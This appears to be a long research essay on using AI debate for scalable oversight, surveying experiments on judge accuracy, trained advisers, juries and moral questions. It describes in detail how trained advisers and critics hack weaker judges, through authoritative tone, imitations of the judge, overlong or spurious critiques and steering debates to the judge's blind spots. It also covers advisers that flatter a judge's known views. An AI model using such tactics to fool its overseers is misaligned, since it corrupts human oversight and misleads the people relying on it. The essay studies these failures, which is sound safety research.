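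On the programming problems, adding a second adviser to defend its own solution did not help the way adding a critic did, so the critic's benefit did not come just from extra computation. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Rebuttals may matter more in other settings, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that an extra turn helped more when the judge was weaker.

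Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They recommend relying on debate only after testing whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. Developers can run these tests only on problems whose answers they know. On questions that nobody can check, they would have to assume that the critic is still better than the judge.

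### Larger gaps in ability

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined how the result changes as the gap in ability between advisers and judges grows. They used Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win 91% of the time. The researchers gave each model one rating as an adviser and another as a judge, then compared both with its rating for general ability.

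More capable models were better judges but not more successful advisers. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests that a good judge could remain effective even against extremely persuasive advisers. They expected advisers' ratings to stay level, since the two advisers argue against each other.

They estimate a much lower success rate for debate when the gap is large, at 51.7% if the supervised system has a 400-point lead in general ability. That is barely better than a coin toss, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.07. The estimate already allows for intermediate models that each supervise the next, but it assumes that ratings continue along straight lines drawn through results from models available in early 2025. The researchers used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset, more capable models were hardly better judges.

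Other experiments don't show a simple relationship between how far judges are behind the advisers and how much debate helps them. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped human judges, who were probably furthest behind the advisers, but Gemma 3 4B ended up judging no better than chance. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, when advisers and judges had the same information, debate helped only slightly, if at all, and only when the judge was weaker than the advisers but not too weak.

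### Panels of judges

Combining several people's verdicts might give stronger evidence than one person's. If each judge were right 57.6% of the time, as people were after debate, and the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote would need more than 100 judges to be right 95% of the time.

But people who share a false belief tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, weighted voting was 86.1% accurate (a ratio of 6.2) in groups where most people had started with the true general belief, but only 44.4% accurate in groups where most had started with the false one. Someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which kind of group had voted.

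Discussion did not make people more accurate either. Some participants talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

Discussion among copies of one model may even favour the wrong answer. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that alone had the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, minority judges gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6% of the time. A minority judge's change of answer was therefore evidence against its new answer, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 in panels of three and 0.5 in panels of seven. The cause is unclear, and after accounting for the judges' confidence, the difference could have been due to chance.

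Panels that mixed models from different companies showed the opposite pattern. In panels of seven, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers 27.8% of the time and right ones 11.1% of the time. A change of mind was therefore evidence for the new answer, because it was 2.5 times as likely when the old answer was wrong. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The researchers had also given the judges in mixed panels different demographic personas, so the variety of models may not be the only reason. In the uniform panels, requiring consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

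Even a mixed panel may add little if its members share most of their errors, as the most accurate judges did in *SLMJury* (2026). When small models judged whether answers were correct, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, which used a third of the computation.

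## What happens when advisers are trained to win

The advisers in most of these experiments were ordinary models that researchers had told to argue for an answer. To supervise a superhuman system with debate, developers would train the advisers, rewarding them whenever the judge takes their side. An adviser could learn to win by finding better evidence and exposing more of its rival's mistakes, or by exploiting the mistakes the judge tends to make. The judge becomes more accurate only if training helps the adviser with the right answer more than it helps the one with the wrong answer.

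### Early results from reading comprehension

The highest accuracy for human judges, 88%, came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Akbir Khan and colleagues made advisers more persuasive without training them, by having each one write 16 versions of an argument and use the version that a model judge rated most convincing. Judges were more accurate when the advisers were more persuasive.

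Submitting the most convincing of many drafts tests the judge in much the same way as training does. Suppose 2% of an adviser's drafts contain a trick that the judge finds more convincing than any honest argument. The chance that the adviser submits the trick rises from 2% with one draft to 28% if it picks the most convincing of 16, and 87% if it picks from 100. A lone adviser would benefit whenever it submitted the trick, but in a debate the trick still has to convince the judge after the opponent replies.

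The first successful attempt at real training came later that year, when Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained a model by having it debate itself (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% at the start to 67% when fully trained. Training also raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points, an improvement far too consistent to be due to chance. For a judge who starts at 70% accuracy, that gain would raise the likelihood ratio of a verdict from 2.3 to 2.8.

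They also trained a lone adviser to persuade the judge. The judge sided with it 36% of the time before training and 50% afterwards, but did not become more accurate.

In both experiments, the advisers had read stories that the judge had not, the setting in which debate has worked best. The advisers were also assigned the answers they defended, so half of the training was practice at defending false ones.

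### Training against a judge that can be fooled

Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed both features in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026. Their adviser chose its own answers, and the judge saw the same problems as the adviser. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high school students.

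The adviser, a model in the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote a solution. In some runs, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. It gave eight separate verdicts on whether the adviser's final answer was right. If six were favourable, the adviser received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Training updated the adviser and the critic but not the judge.

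An adviser in this position can earn its reward by solving the problem or by judge hacking, which is exploiting the judge's systematic errors. Without a critic, it increasingly hacked the judge. Its accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge approved more and more solutions. The adviser learned to sound authoritative, skip steps and add text that imitated the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such imitations by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

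Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which they calculated from the number of solutions in each category:

(right accepted × wrong rejected − wrong accepted × right rejected) / √(accepted × rejected × right × wrong)

Perfect verdicts score 1. Verdicts unrelated to the truth score 0 and have a likelihood ratio of 1. The table below uses invented numbers to show how a judge's approval can become both more common and less informative. The adviser solves 700 of 1,000 problems in both rows.

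| Stage | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Adviser's average reward | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge hacking | 630 of 700 | 90 of 300 | 0.72 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| After judge hacking | 686 of 700 | 270 of 300 | 0.96 | 1.1 | 0.18 |

In the real experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. The researchers also trained a model on the true answers to estimate the best achievable result.

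| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was really higher. They admit this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

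The stability is more important than the extra two points. Developers would use this kind of training on questions whose answers they don't know, so they would see the adviser's reward but not its accuracy. Without a critic, the reward keeps rising after accuracy starts to fall, so developers couldn't tell when to stop and could reach 72.6% only by luck. With a critic, they can train for too long and the adviser will still be close to its best accuracy.

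This stability requires more computing time. To keep the two roles balanced, the researchers made each training update a quarter of its usual size and devoted only half of the training to improving solutions. Two remedies that needed less computing did worse than using the judge alone. When the judge chose the better of two solutions, the adviser learned to exploit the judge even faster. When the adviser had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell rapidly.

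### The limit on what the critic could say

Debate training did not work until the researchers limited the length of the critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more, won almost every debate, and the adviser's accuracy collapsed. The judge was biased towards long critiques, and the critic had learned to exploit this. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented the collapse. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the advisers.

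A word limit also restricts honest criticism. A critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake to a weaker judge, who may otherwise accept a wrong solution.

Even with the limits, the critic did not always argue honestly. It pointed out real gaps in the adviser's reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. Under some versions of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm that a solution was right if it found no serious flaw. It often did this early in training but rarely by the end, because objecting earned it more reward. If a critic objects to every solution, the judge can learn nothing from the fact that it objected, only from the content of the objection.

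The researchers don't consider this a failure in itself. In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side as strongly as possible. After training, they keep only the adviser's first answer, so the critic's honesty matters to them only if it affects that answer. People who use the trained adviser therefore don't hear a debate, and have to trust that the critic's objections during training made the adviser more accurate.

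Another experiment suggests that an adviser that knows the truth can still struggle to convince a judge of it. The researchers trained a critic using the true answers and rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict on both correct and incorrect solutions. In a separate test, the same model learned to recognise correct solutions reasonably well, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from.

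To test whether a weaker judge benefits from hearing the adviser reply to the critic, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to fewer than 50 words. The judge's reliability then declined fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the adviser could also reply. When it could reply, the adviser was nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The judge's verdicts improved even though much of the arguing was bad. The critic often invented errors, and the adviser used its reply partly to attack the critic.

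### Whether the critic needs training too

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, also with mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge. The adviser became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and judge hacking got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in this experiment could already solve most of the problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to limit how long it could reason.

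An adviser can improve while its judge deteriorates. Suppose a critic is so intimidating that the judge accepts only 10% of right solutions and 3% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about 90% of right solutions, and a rejection is almost no evidence that a solution is wrong. But an acceptance is still evidence that a solution is right, with a likelihood ratio of 3.3, and training still favours right solutions because they earn more reward on average than wrong ones. The adviser stops improving if the critic becomes good enough to get every solution rejected.

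The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the adviser and its critic separately in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026). Like Khan and colleagues, the group selected the most successful arguments instead of training the models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500. A weaker model estimated how likely the adviser was to be right after each exchange. The researchers could then calculate how accurate the adviser would be if it, its critic or both chose the best of a given number of attempts.

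The questions were programming problems, visual puzzles and mathematical proofs written for a computer to check. Without a critic, selecting the solutions the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. But on the programming problems it lowered accuracy, even as the adviser became more successful at persuading the judge. Adding a critic reduced this problem. Letting the adviser reply helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but made results worse on the proofs.

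A critic that only followed its instructions was about as useful as one whose arguments the researchers had selected for beating the adviser. This is surprising, because debate is supposed to work by having each adviser improve in response to the other.

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary tests, critics that did not learn alongside the adviser were no better than having no critic, and they consider it essential to train both. The two results may be compatible, because a fixed critic could be good enough until the adviser learns to beat it, and selecting from up to 20 solutions may not put enough pressure on the critic to show this. Arcadia Alignment also suggests this explanation, but says its results don't settle the question. The main analysis used only 28 questions, so small benefits from a better critic would have been hard to detect.

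Selection also works on one question at a time, whereas training can teach an adviser a trick that works on all of them. When Kenton and colleagues trained their model on only a fifth of the problems, its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its ability to solve them. They suggest that the judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, an adviser rewarded for judge hacking on a few questions could learn to do it on all of them.

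### How a dishonest adviser finds the judge's blind spots

A word limit deals with one known weakness of human judges, but they have many others, and nobody has a complete list. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debate is vulnerable whenever the judge makes systematic errors. Voudouris developed the argument further with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026).

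An adviser can steer the debate towards those errors, as the liar in the prime-counting example could by hiding its extra prime at 91. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of small claims. If debates ended on claims chosen at random, the verdict would be wrong 1% of the time. But a liar who can steer the debate to any of 100 claims has a 63% chance of finding at least one that the judge gets wrong. An adviser can learn to do this without a theory of human psychology, because training rewards whatever wins debates.

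An untrained adviser may rarely come across a judge's blind spots, so a judge who does well in experiments with untrained advisers could do much worse once the advisers have practised in thousands of debates.

Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. If each juror is wrong about 20% of claims, and their errors are independent, the majority of an 11-person jury would be wrong about roughly 1.2% of claims. A liar with 1,000 claims to choose from could then expect to find about 12 that fool the majority. With 51 jurors, the majority would be wrong about fewer than one claim in a million, and the liar would probably find none. So a jury facing trained advisers has to be much larger than one that hears claims chosen at random.

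A jury can also be wrong more often than a single judge. If 60% of people share a misconception, a single judge has a 60% chance of being wrong about it, while the majority of a jury of 51 people chosen at random has about a 93% chance. A larger jury would be even more likely to be wrong, and an adviser that finds the misconception can use it repeatedly. A jury therefore needs members who make different mistakes.

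Carro and colleagues tested juries partly in response to this argument, with mixed results. But their advisers weren't trained to win and had to defend fixed statements. The experiment shows how juries cope with typical arguments, but it didn't test them against an adviser that searches for their weaknesses.

### Questions without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues used mathematics because they could check the answers. They want to use debate for work that has no answer key, such as summarising long documents, doing open-ended research and weighing competing values. There are reasons to expect worse results on such tasks.

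A judge can catch a wrong answer in mathematics by doing the calculations. When no fact can settle a question, Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or flattering ones. Some questions have definite answers that the judge still can't check. AISI, the institute where Voudouris works, gives the example of people judging code when they can't tell from reading it whether it will run.

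The gap between judge and adviser was also small. The judge could solve two-thirds of the problems alone, and its design and training were similar to the adviser's. A person supervising a superhuman system would be able to check much less.

Mathematics may have been unusually difficult for debate in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the adviser's final answer was right, and an adviser can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Even after the critic exposed a flaw, the judge might have had to solve the problem to reach a verdict. Critics could be more useful in judging research reports, where a serious flaw in the reasoning is enough reason to reject the conclusion.

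Debate also depends on the advisers trying to win. Kenton and colleagues tested this by instructing the adviser to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, and the adviser's peak accuracy was about the same as usual. They call this a mild test because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that was only told to deceive. Their plan relies on starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude and using debate to keep them that way.

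Without an answer key, developers would also find it harder to notice that training was going wrong. If a critic won almost every debate, they could see that and shorten its critiques. But if it won 60% of debates, they couldn't tell from the win rate whether it was exposing real mistakes or exploiting the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest experimenting with small models and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, as a substitute for the true answers. This would reveal errors that only the weaker judge makes, but not errors that both models share, which an adviser could learn to exploit without anyone noticing.

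## Why moral questions are harder to settle by debate

OpenAI's researchers found it extremely difficult to lie about whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog. But they acknowledged that someone could accept this result and still doubt that debate works for complex moral questions. In their 2018 paper, they ask, "will humans be convincible away from initially wrong moral sentiments?"

A judge who is wrong about a photo can look at the disputed pixel, but one who believes that the suffering of foreigners matters less than the suffering of neighbours may never meet anything in a debate that forces them to reconsider. OpenAI suggested choosing a subject on which people who answer alone tend to be biased, and measuring whether the bias shrinks as debates grow from one step to two or three. To run this experiment on a moral subject, researchers would first have to agree on which answers are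 biased.

### What a factual debate can end in

A factual debate can end in something the judge can check, such as a contract clause or whether 99 is prime. OpenAI considers this essential, and notes that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if the coin stays hidden. A moral debate may contain many facts that the judge can check, but the judge cannot look up the answer itself.

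A debate can also end at an inference that both advisers accept, such as a step in a mathematical proof. Moral arguments contain valid inferences too, but a valid inference shows only that someone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Mathematicians usually agree on their starting points, whereas an adviser in a moral debate can avoid an unwelcome conclusion by rejecting a premise.

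Moral questions also lack an answer key, so nobody can measure judges' accuracy or calculate the likelihood ratio of a verdict. Researchers could test debate on moral claims that almost everyone accepts, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong. But people don't need debate to settle those claims, and success on them might not carry over to claims that people disagree about.

Moral knowledge may still be possible. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog points out that people know many things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after moving out of view and that the universe did not spring into existence five minutes ago looking billions of years old. A judge might know moral truths in a similar way, but there is no method for catching the judge's mistakes.

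### A debate about two populations

Suppose two advisers debate which of two worlds is better. The small world has a million people with wonderful lives. The large world has a billion people with lives barely worth living, meaning the good in each life only just outweighs the bad. The table gives each life a score, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad overall, and includes a middle world that one adviser will need.

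| World | People and their scores | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| Middle | 1 million at 100 and 999 million at 1 | 1,099 million | 1.1 |
| Large | 1 billion at 2 | 2,000 million | 2 |

Derek Parfit, the philosopher who made this kind of comparison famous, called the view that the large world is better the repugnant conclusion.

Some of the advisers' disagreements could be factual, such as whether the large world could feed everyone or whether a single epidemic could wipe out the small one. They can settle these disputes with evidence, or agree to assume that both worlds would last equally long. An adviser can also correct a judge who mistakenly imagines the large world as a famine, where lives would score below zero.

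Next comes a dispute about logic. The adviser defending the large world argues in three steps:

1. The middle world is at least as good as the small one. It has the same million people, who are just as happy, and everyone else in it has a life worth living.
2. The large world is better than the middle one. It has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality.
3. If the large world is better than the middle one, and the middle one is at least as good as the small one, then the large world is better than the small one.

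A judge with no training in philosophy can check the arithmetic and see that the conclusion follows. An opponent who denied that it follows would deserve to lose, just as in a debate about mathematics.

The opponent will do better to reject the first step and say that adding 999 million barely worthwhile lives makes a world worse. It might argue that a world is only as good as its average life. The first adviser can refute this principle by describing a world where everyone suffers at −100. Adding people who suffer at −90 would raise the average, so the principle implies that adding them improves the world. Most judges will find that absurd, and Bentham's Bulldog lists the failure of this principle among the things philosophers plausibly know by now.

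But the opponent can drop the principle and keep its answer. It can say that the small world is obviously better, and that this is more certain than any premise in the argument against it. The judge must then weigh the intuition that nobody makes a world worse by adding people whose lives are worth living and who harm no one against the intuition that a million wonderful lives are better than a billion barely worthwhile ones. If the second and third steps of the argument are right, at least one of these intuitions is false, but facts and logic don't settle which one, and many judges find both plausible.

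OpenAI's rule that exposing one flaw is enough to win doesn't work well for moral questions, because each adviser can show that its rival's answer requires giving up something plausible. If the judge treats that as a fatal flaw, both advisers have exposed one, and the winner may be whichever did so last.

How the advisers present a moral question can also decide the verdict. One adviser can ask whether the judge would have stopped 999 million people from living lives they were glad to have. The other can ask whether the judge would give up everything that makes life wonderful for a larger population. Neither question misdescribes the choice. An adviser can also get the judge to agree to a harmless-looking first step before revealing where it leads, while its rival would rather start with the conclusion and work backwards.

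### How much order and framing matter

Experiments with AI models suggest that these effects can be large. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing those on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed the posts in pairs for up to four rounds. Each model could blame the writer, the other person, both or neither, or say it needed more information. The procedure was closer to joint resolution than to OpenAI's debates, because no judge chose between the models and their rewards were not opposed.

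In one format, the two models answered simultaneously. In the other, they took turns, so the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own. GPT-4.1 was much more compliant when it answered second. When the models answered simultaneously, it changed its initial verdict on 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict on 28.2% and Gemini on 41.2%. When GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round on nearly 90% of dilemmas, compared with 66% when they answered simultaneously and 40% when GPT-4.1 went first.

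The speaking order could also change who got the blame. When all three models took turns, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, more than 70% of the discussions ended by finding the writer not in the wrong. This effect disappeared when Claude went second. Yet the three models agreed on almost every dilemma, so someone who saw only the final verdicts could not have told that the order affected them.

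GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, and Claude to constructive dialogue. When models that began by disagreeing reached a consensus, the overlap between the values they cited rose by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% when they never agreed. The models may have persuaded each other about which values mattered, or borrowed each other's reasons to justify verdicts they had already adopted.

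In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, the same researchers (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) then changed how the stories were told without changing the conflict. Four models judged 2,939 posts from the forum, without debate. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts, about what the models' own randomness would produce. Retelling the story from a different point of view, for instance in the third person, changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that all preserved the central conflict.

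These figures limit how accurate the models could be, even though nobody has the right answers. If every dilemma has one correct verdict, then whenever two versions of a story lead to different verdicts, at least one is wrong. With 24.3% of verdicts changing, the models' average accuracy over the two versions can be at most about 88%. It could be far lower, because a model can also give the same wrong verdict both times.

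The instructions mattered even more. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for verdicts in three ways, including requesting an explanation first and giving no instructions. Only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same all three times.

An opponent can object to a slanted description, but the judge still has to hear the question described in some way. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not guarantee that the advisers framed the question fairly.

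### Advisers that argue for what they believe

Honesty requires only that an adviser believes what it argues, so an adviser can be honest about a moral question even when nobody knows whether it is right. If advisers that are honest in this sense are more persuasive, debate might still favour sincere moral advice. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they are more persuasive, using o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as advisers.

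The researchers began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model for its opinion five times, then reworded the question and asked again. They kept only the 145 questions that each of the four models answered consistently. The models then debated each other in every pairing, with three turns of about 200 words each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner.

All four advisers were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues see this as support for OpenAI's claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

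The judge's behaviour suggests another explanation. When advisers wrote simultaneously, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, with every model arguing for both answers. On average, 84.5% of the verdicts on a question favoured the same answer, whereas coin tosses would have produced about 58%. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge was largely following its own prior beliefs. Models trained on similar text may hold similar moral opinions. An adviser that argued for its own belief was therefore probably often arguing for the judge's too, and the debate would confirm any false belief they shared.

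The judge may instead have kept choosing the same answer because the arguments for it were better. In a factual experiment, researchers could check by looking up the correct answer. With a moral question they can't look it up, so they can't distinguish a judge that recognises moral truth from one that is consistently prejudiced.

In another part of the experiment, an adviser chose its side after reading a description of the judge. The researchers wrote each description to clash with the adviser's own opinion. For example, an adviser that put duty before revenge might read that the judge was vindictive and sympathised with vigilantes. Advisers often abandoned their own opinion for the one they expected the judge to like, but rarely did so without a description. Letting advisers choose their side is particularly risky on moral questions, because there is no checkable fact to expose an adviser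 that is flattering the judge.

Carro and colleagues also found that when advisers took turns, the one that spoke second won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings. Some of this advantage may have come from the side it was defending. The adviser that chose a side tended to pick whatever suited the described judge, but the actual judge had instructions to be objective and usually stuck to its own preference. The other adviser may often have been left with the answer that judge already favoured.

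Finally, the researchers had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own opinion. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's opinion as clearer, more relevant and better supported. A judge who rewards the better-written argument could therefore favor the adviser that is arguing against its own opinion.

### Declaring a winner when people are divided

An adviser in the population debate could argue that neither world is clearly better. OpenAI wanted to allow this, so it proposed that judges reward an adviser for admitting ignorance if the adviser can show that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare, and Bob would then have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets.

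The judge has to be neither too receptive nor too dismissive when an adviser argues that a question is too uncertain to settle. If advisers can always win this way, debate won't settle any questions, and developers would soon notice. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which judges keep declaring winners on questions they should leave open.

Model judges seem prone to this second failure. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) used about 900 questions that people disagree on or have not settled, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems. Each had two defensible answers. One was whether a patient should undergo a procedure that would paralyse them but save four others from paralysis. Five models answered the questions directly, judged pairs of written answers, and took part in debates. In each debate, two copies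 of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy could pick a winner or call a tie.

In almost every case, the models took sides more often after debates on moral dilemmas and controversial questions than when they answered directly. Changing which models argued made little difference to how often a given judge stayed neutral, which suggests that the decisiveness came from the judges themselves rather than from unusually good arguments. On the questions for which the researchers had human answers, the more decisive judges were also further from the way human opinion was divided.

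A model can be right to take a side on a divisive question. People may disagree because half of them are wrong, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that some of these questions call for a definite answer. But when people are evenly divided and a model declares a winner regardless of who argued, its verdict mostly reflects the view it already leaned towards.

### Two accounts of a correct moral verdict

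So far, "correct" has meant that the judge accepts a true claim. How that definition applies to moral claims depends on what makes them true.

On one account, moral truths, such as whether the large world is better, don't depend on what anyone thinks, just as 91 was divisible by 7 before anyone worked it out. The likelihood ratio then has its usual meaning, but nobody can measure it. The main danger is that the judge starts with the wrong intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that careful reflection might only make someone's beliefs more coherent without correcting the original error. A judge who starts with a mistaken view about which beings matter could follow every argument correctly and still end up with a consistent but mistaken morality.

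On the other account, the correct verdict is the one the judge would endorse with full information and enough time to reflect. This makes the judge's own intuitions relevant evidence instead of possible errors about something external. This account also seems easier to test. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if moral truth depends on what people would value in certain conditions, AI systems should find it easier to discover, because we can check what people would value.

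Moral questions are harder to settle by debate because the debate may change what the judge would endorse. Suppose 100 people would each think about the two worlds for a year if left alone, and 60 would conclude that the small one is better. Instead, they hear a series of debates, after which 80 prefer the large world and still prefer it after long reflection. If researchers ask them at the end, every verdict matches the judge's considered opinion, so debate appears 100% accurate. But at least 40 of the verdicts are wrong if the standard is what the same people would have concluded alone.

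The debates may have taught those 40 people something. A person who learns that fish can feel pain and stops fishing for sport has changed their mind for a good reason, and nobody would treat their earlier opinion as the standard. But someone who changes their mind because an adviser described one option more vividly has not learned anything relevant. To use reflection as a standard, we have to say which influences belong to reflection and which corrupt it, and advisers could disagree about that too.

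An experiment could detect some of the corruption. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear the same arguments in different orders, then ask for their opinions months later. If the groups still disagreed, their opinions would depend on the order of the arguments, which shouldn't matter on either account. Agreement wouldn't rule out corruption, because the arguments might have misled both groups in the same direction.

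### Sincere advisers with mistaken moral views

An AI adviser can mislead people about morality without bad intentions. Suppose developers try to improve an AI system's moral philosophy by having professional philosophers grade its arguments. The training will reward whatever the philosophers find convincing, whether or not it is correct. The system could then sincerely recommend a mistaken ethical theory and convince almost everyone, and society might make decisions that later generations can't undo.

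Developers could try to prevent this by penalising the system whenever it convinces a judge of something provably false. But they can do this only on questions with known answers, so the system might learn to be careful about mathematics and history and remain just as persuasive about ethics.

Wei Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, explains why people may be easy to mislead in this way. Machine learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, or when given inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses, and warns that even AI systems on our side might accidentally corrupt our values.

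The population example is far outside ordinary experience. People learned their moral reactions from families, friends and small communities, so an intuition that works well for dividing food among five people may be useless for comparing whole worlds. Advisers who are rewarded for winning have a reason to bring up such cases, because the judge's reactions to them may be easier to influence. This would be judge hacking, and the judge would have no way to discover it because there would be no answer to look up afterwards.

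Adding an opponent may not protect the judge enough. If a debater can use clever arguments to persuade a judge to accept a false moral theory, a debater can presumably also use them to persuade the judge to give up a true one. Someone who asks for the best counterargument to every argument would then be exposed to twice as much persuasion.

In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed whether people need to solve "metaphilosophy" before they can trust AI systems with crucial questions about the long-run future. Metaphilosophy studies what philosophy is and how it makes progress. If we understood that well enough, a judge might be able to check an adviser's method even when the judge couldn't check its conclusion.

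### What debate can still contribute

Much moral disagreement is about facts rather than values. Two people who argue about whether a city should ban cars from its centre may both care about health and local shops, and disagree only about how the ban would affect either. Debate can help with that as it does with other factual questions. It can also show people that their own opinions conflict with one another. The three-step argument about populations doesn't establish which world is better, but it gives a judge who had never noticed the conflict between the two intuitions a better understanding of the problem.

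Removing inconsistency is valuable, but it is easy to mistake for getting closer to the truth. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small model, Gemma-4 4B, to write better moral arguments. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables* and used a logic program to confirm that no action could fulfil both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the point of view of an assigned ethical theory. The model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the winning arguments.

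This was a contest between arguments, without the back-and-forth of a debate. But as in a moral debate with no answer key, the winner was whichever case the judge considered better. The judge's preferences were reasonable. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, the untrained model agreed with those people 78.5% of the time, counting only cases where it gave the same verdict regardless of which argument came first.

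| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the questioner's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive, used words like "must" and "should" more often, and was less than half as likely to change its verdict when the options appeared in a different order. But its judgment did not improve. It was about as likely as before to agree with both sides of the same dispute, more likely to accept a questioner's framing, and slightly worse at interpreting fables.

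The improvement in consistency raised only the upper limit on the model's accuracy. If one option in each dilemma is right, a model that changes its verdict 14.3% of the time can average at most about 93% accuracy, which gives a likelihood ratio of 13 if its errors are evenly spread. If it changes its verdict 6.6% of the time, the limit is about 97% and the ratio is 29. The experiment doesn't show that the model came any closer to either limit.

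De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts needs premises, and the questioner's are the easiest to find. In a debate, an opponent would have a reason to challenge those premises, so the result might be better. The evidence is also limited to one small model, trained once in each configuration, and interpreting a fable is not quite the same as knowing right from wrong. The experiment is best read as a warning to developers who might rely on consistency when they have no answer key.

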